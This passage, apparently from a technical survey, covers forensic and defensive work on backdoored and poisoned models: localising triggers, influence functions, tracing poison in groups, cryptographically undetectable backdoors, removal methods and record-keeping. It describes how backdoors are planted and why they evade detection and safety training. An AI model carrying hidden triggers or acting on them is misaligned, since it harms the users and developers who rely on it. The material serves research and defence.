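Such a pattern can reveal the trigger without causing the misbehaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports experiments on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, in which harmless triggers made the model continue English text in French or German. Some patterns distinguished prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, but suppressing many of these patterns rarely stopped the language change, and activating them rarely caused it. The patterns that controlled the change were mostly in the running total that each layer adds to and passes on.

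In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) located similar backdoors, planted during pretraining, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They copied activations from a run with the trigger into a run without it, one component at a time, and noted which copies changed the output. For attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, their overlap scores imply that three to six of the ten heads most involved in the trigger were also among the ten most involved in the model's normal choice of language. Switching those heads off to disable the backdoor could therefore damage the model's ordinary use of language.

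The trigger can be hard to detect despite the shared components. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), classifiers that identify the language from the 8-billion-parameter model's activations still detected English in the middle and late layers, although the model was about to switch to French. A defence that searched those layers for signs of French would have found none.

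In all these experiments, the researchers already knew the trigger. The methods can help locate a known backdoor, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't produce the activations that the methods compare.

### Estimating the influence of one training example

A developer who finds unwanted behavior in a model may want to know which training examples caused it. The direct test is to remove one example, retrain and see what changes, but repeating this for millions of documents is impractical. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

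Let $\theta^*$ be the trained parameters, $z$ a training example and $z'$ the behaviour to explain, such as a malicious answer to a prompt with the trigger. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta^*, z)$ shows how the loss on $z$ changes as each parameter changes, and the Hessian $H$ is a table of the curvature of the average training loss. If training has reached a minimum, removing $z$ from $n$ examples moves the minimum by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(\theta^*, z)$. The loss on $z'$ then changes by about $1/n$ times

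$$\mathcal{I}(z,z') = \nabla L(\theta^*, z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\theta^*, z)$$

A large positive score means that without $z$ the malicious answer would have been less likely.

Suppose the model is a single number fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a loss of half the squared error. The best fit is the average, 4. For the example 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing it will move the fit by −6/4, to 2.5. The true new average is 2. The prediction is off by 0.5 because the formula treats the removal as a tiny change, which is a good approximation with thousands of examples but not with four.

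Influence functions have more serious problems with large neural networks. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely train these networks to a minimum, and that the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions, so the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ may not exist. The usual corrections change what the score measures. For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ would also have $10^{18}$ entries. Researchers have applied influence functions to models with about 50 billion parameters, as *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) notes, but only by approximating $H$. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't use the Hessian.

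Storage is another obstacle. *LoRIF* (2026) explains that answering repeated questions about a large dataset requires storing or recomputing a gradient for every example. At two bytes per number, the gradients of a billion-parameter model for 260 million documents would take up about 520 petabytes. Researchers therefore compress them, which loses some information.

To test whether the scores find the right examples, Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair saw every example of a certain fact or grammatical pattern, and the other saw none. This confirmed which examples had taught it to the model. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting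 a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Scoring each training example by the effect of removing it is particularly unreliable for poisoning, which works through a group of examples. If 250 documents together created a backdoor, it may work just as well after any one of them is removed, so each document can have a score near zero.

### Tracing poison in groups

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, avoided this problem by judging groups of examples. Their tool starts from one observed attack, an input $x_a$ that the model wrongly labelled $y_a$. It sorts the training data into two clusters according to how each example affects the parameters, then adjusts the model to forget one cluster. If $F$ is the original model and $F^-$ the adjusted one, the cluster is innocent when

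$$L(F(x_a), y_a) \ge L(F^-(x_a), y_a)$$

When unlearning a cluster does not lower the model's confidence in the attacker's label, the tool sets that cluster aside, divides the remaining data again and repeats until it can't remove anything more.

In tests on image and malware classifiers, Shan and colleagues' method for tracing poisoned training data found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. In one attack, 5,000 of the 50,000 small photographs in a dataset were poisoned. The method's average results correspond to finding about 4,945 of them and wrongly flagging about 25 clean ones. Influence functions stayed below 69% on both measures for the same attack. On a dataset of 1.3 million images, Shan and colleagues stopped the influence-function calculation after 15 days.

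The backdoor attacks on images used a poison rate of 10%, far above the 0.00016% that was enough for Souly and colleagues' largest model. At a rate that low, the poison could easily end up in a cluster with millions of clean documents. The tool also needs the complete training data and at least one attack that someone has noticed. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) later extended this kind of tracing to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data. Its method traces a misclassification back to the participants responsible.

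### Matching outputs to training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) links the answers of open language models to trillions of tokens of training text. It finds the longest passages in an answer that also occur word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents containing them, but it doesn't estimate how much those documents influenced the answer. An index makes the search fast even for a huge dataset.

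Small changes in wording make OLMoTrace less effective. In tests on computer code with renamed variables, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens but fell far behind another tool on passages longer than 15 tokens. Each new name interrupts a match, and the short fragments that remain occur in many documents.

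A match also doesn't show that the document caused the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision itself. For a backdoor, exact search is most useful once an investigator has recovered the trigger and can search the training data for it instead of for the model's output, because poisoned documents usually contain the trigger.

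### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may not be enough if the person who trained the model is the attacker. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a service that changes a few digits of their application so that the model approves it. They prove that in some cases the bank has no practical way to discover the backdoor.

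Their definition of undetectable covers every test $D$ that runs in a reasonable time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size:

$$\big|\Pr[D \text{ flags a backdoored model}] - \Pr[D \text{ flags a clean model}]\big| \approx 0$$

If a test flags 5% of clean models, it flags about 5% of backdoored ones, so a flag carries no information.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two versions of its result. In the version for black-box tests, a company that trains a model for a bank builds a check for a digital signature into it. A signature is a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can create. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, and the bank can't produce one by trial and error. This works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions (calculations that are easy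 to do but infeasible to reverse) exist. Someone who can read the model's parameters might still notice the signature check.

The version for white-box tests covers far fewer models, but it holds even if the bank sees all the parameters and the training data. It applies only to networks with one hidden layer whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company chooses numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. To find the pattern, the bank would have to solve certain lattice problems, whose difficulty some modern encryption also relies on. For another kind of network, it would have to solve a hard problem about graphs. If someone found a fast way to solve one of these problems, the proof based on it would no longer apply.

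Neither version covers a stranger who poisons web pages, because that person doesn't control the training program or its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoned data would probably leave traces that a white-box test could find.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) criticises one of the 2022 constructions for giving the backdoor's owner no extra power, since someone without the key could efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well. The paper's own backdoor lets the trainer turn any input into a different one that produces almost the same output, which nobody else can do efficiently. It works in deep networks, and no test can reliably detect it, however long the test runs. If the first layer compresses $n$ input values to $m$, the difference in the formula above is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$,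 ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing a million values to 100 gives about 1%. But this proof also requires a random first layer that training does not change, and developers of language models normally train every layer. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern image classifiers. Defences that inspect the parameters failed in its experiments, but its formal proof covers only an idealised case.

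### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

One example is a program that adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, a user can pick a random number, such as 47, and have the program compute 20 + 47, which is 67, and 30 − 47, which is 83 modulo 100. The user then has the program add 67 and 83, which gives 50. All three answers are right about $0.85^3$, or 61%, of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result will almost certainly give the right sum, even if the user doesn't know which inputs are bad.

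Similar methods provably work for some machine learning tasks, such as those where the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula. These methods depend on replacing one question with several random ones whose answers can be combined. It's hard to see how to do that for a request to summarise a contract.

Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over many noisy copies of an input, is easier to apply. It can stop a backdoor that relies on small changes to the input, but an attacker who controls training can make the model wrong throughout the area around a chosen input, so the average is wrong too.

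A customer could also demand a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed program on the agreed data. The 2022 backdoors for random-feature networks need only tampered random numbers, so the customer would have to supply the random numbers used in training or verify their source. Producing the proof takes much more computing than the training. The proof also doesn't help a customer who relies on the trainer to choose the method.

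### Measuring what a repair costs

Developers more often try to remove a backdoor by training the model further or deleting parts of it. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues found that standard safety training didn't remove backdoors from language models, and that training against attacks made the backdoors harder to detect. A developer who knows one trigger can confirm that it has stopped working, but the attacker may have planted others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tests whether removing a known backdoor weakens unknown ones, by removing one backdoor at a time from models that have eight.

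A repair can also damage the model, and researchers usually measure the damage by the fall in accuracy on ordinary inputs. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, show that this number is misleading on its own, because some repairs make any model less accurate. They applied each repair to a poisoned image classifier and also to a twin, trained with the same recipe, schedule and random seed but without the poison. (The software refused a poison rate of zero, so they left up to ten poisoned images among 50,000 and checked that no working backdoor formed.)

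If $Q$ is accuracy before the repair and $Q'$ is accuracy after it, the two quantities are

$$\text{reported cost} = Q_{\text{poisoned}} - Q'_{\text{poisoned}} \qquad \text{tare} = Q_{\text{twin}} - Q'_{\text{twin}}$$

The name comes from the weight of an empty container, which a shopkeeper subtracts from the total. Of eight repairs tested against one standard attack, seven lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined it. Two of the repairs reduced the twin's accuracy more than the poisoned model's.

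A fault in a widely used benchmark, BackdoorBench, made some repairs appear to leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller adjustments, but for three of the sixteen attacks the settings delayed the first reduction until after training had ended, so the resulting models were less accurate than they should have been. Repairs that involved more training then raised their accuracy, and in one case raised the twin's accuracy by 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, the same repairs lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.78 points. Of 48 papers on defences that they read in full, two had relied mainly on the faulty results to claim that a repair did not reduce accuracy.

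Subtracting the accuracy that a clean twin loses under the same procedure does not show how much accuracy the poisoned model loses from having its backdoor removed. The poisoned model started about two points below its twin, which was trained the same way but without the poison. Xu and colleagues can't separate the effect of that gap from the effect of removal, so they report both numbers. Their main results are all for image classifiers. Training a twin is affordable for a fine-tuned language model, but for a pretrained one it would mean paying for pretraining twice.

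### Records and access for examiners

Many of these methods fail if the developer hasn't kept the right information. Shan and colleagues' tool needs the training data, the model and the exact input that went wrong, and it identifies a culprit only if records show where each example came from. Draganov and colleagues also recommend keeping provenance records, auditing finished models and comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. That comparison requires saved checkpoints. Xu and colleagues' twin requires the original training recipe. The table lists each record's purpose and the main objection to keeping it.

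| Record | What an investigator can do with it | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Source and download date of each document | Trace poison to a website or supplier | It identifies an address, not a person |
| The training text | Search for a trigger or a copied passage | Storage, privacy and copyright claims |
| Checkpoints | Find when a fault appeared and restart from before it | Storage, and the cost of retraining |
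| Recipe, schedule and random seed | Train a comparison model | A second training run |
| Logs of inputs and outputs | Replay the incident | They contain users' private messages |

Storing checkpoints costs little compared with training. At two bytes per parameter, 100 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model take up about 2.6 terabytes. An investigator who knows the trigger could test the middle checkpoint, then keep halving the remaining range, and find the 1% of training in which the backdoor appeared in about seven tests. But if an attacker's 250 documents were spread evenly through the data, that 1% would contain only two or three of them, among 2.6 million others.

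Provenance records can also lead to false accusations. If the poison was a comment on a news site, the record points to the site's owner, who did nothing wrong. If it came from an expired domain, the record may list a business that closed years earlier. Shan and colleagues argue that the risk of being caught would deter attackers, which is plausible for a data supplier with a contract but much less so for an anonymous commenter. An insider responsible for the poisoning could also alter the records, unless the developer stores them where that person can't edit them.

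Keeping logs of prompts conflicts most with users' interests. An investigator needs the exact prompt that set off a backdoor, and nobody knows in advance which prompt that will be, so the developer would have to keep every prompt for some time. Deleting the logs after a few weeks limits the harm from a leak but erases the evidence of any attack that takes longer to notice.

To recover triggers or read activations, outside examiners need access to the model's parameters, which customers don't have. Developers have good reason not to hand over the parameters, because a leaked copy would let attackers prepare attacks in private. They could instead let examiners run tests on the developer's computers, but the examiners would then need evidence that the model they tested is the one customers use. Comparing hashes of the parameters can show that two files are identical, but outsiders still have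 to trust the developer about which file its servers are running.
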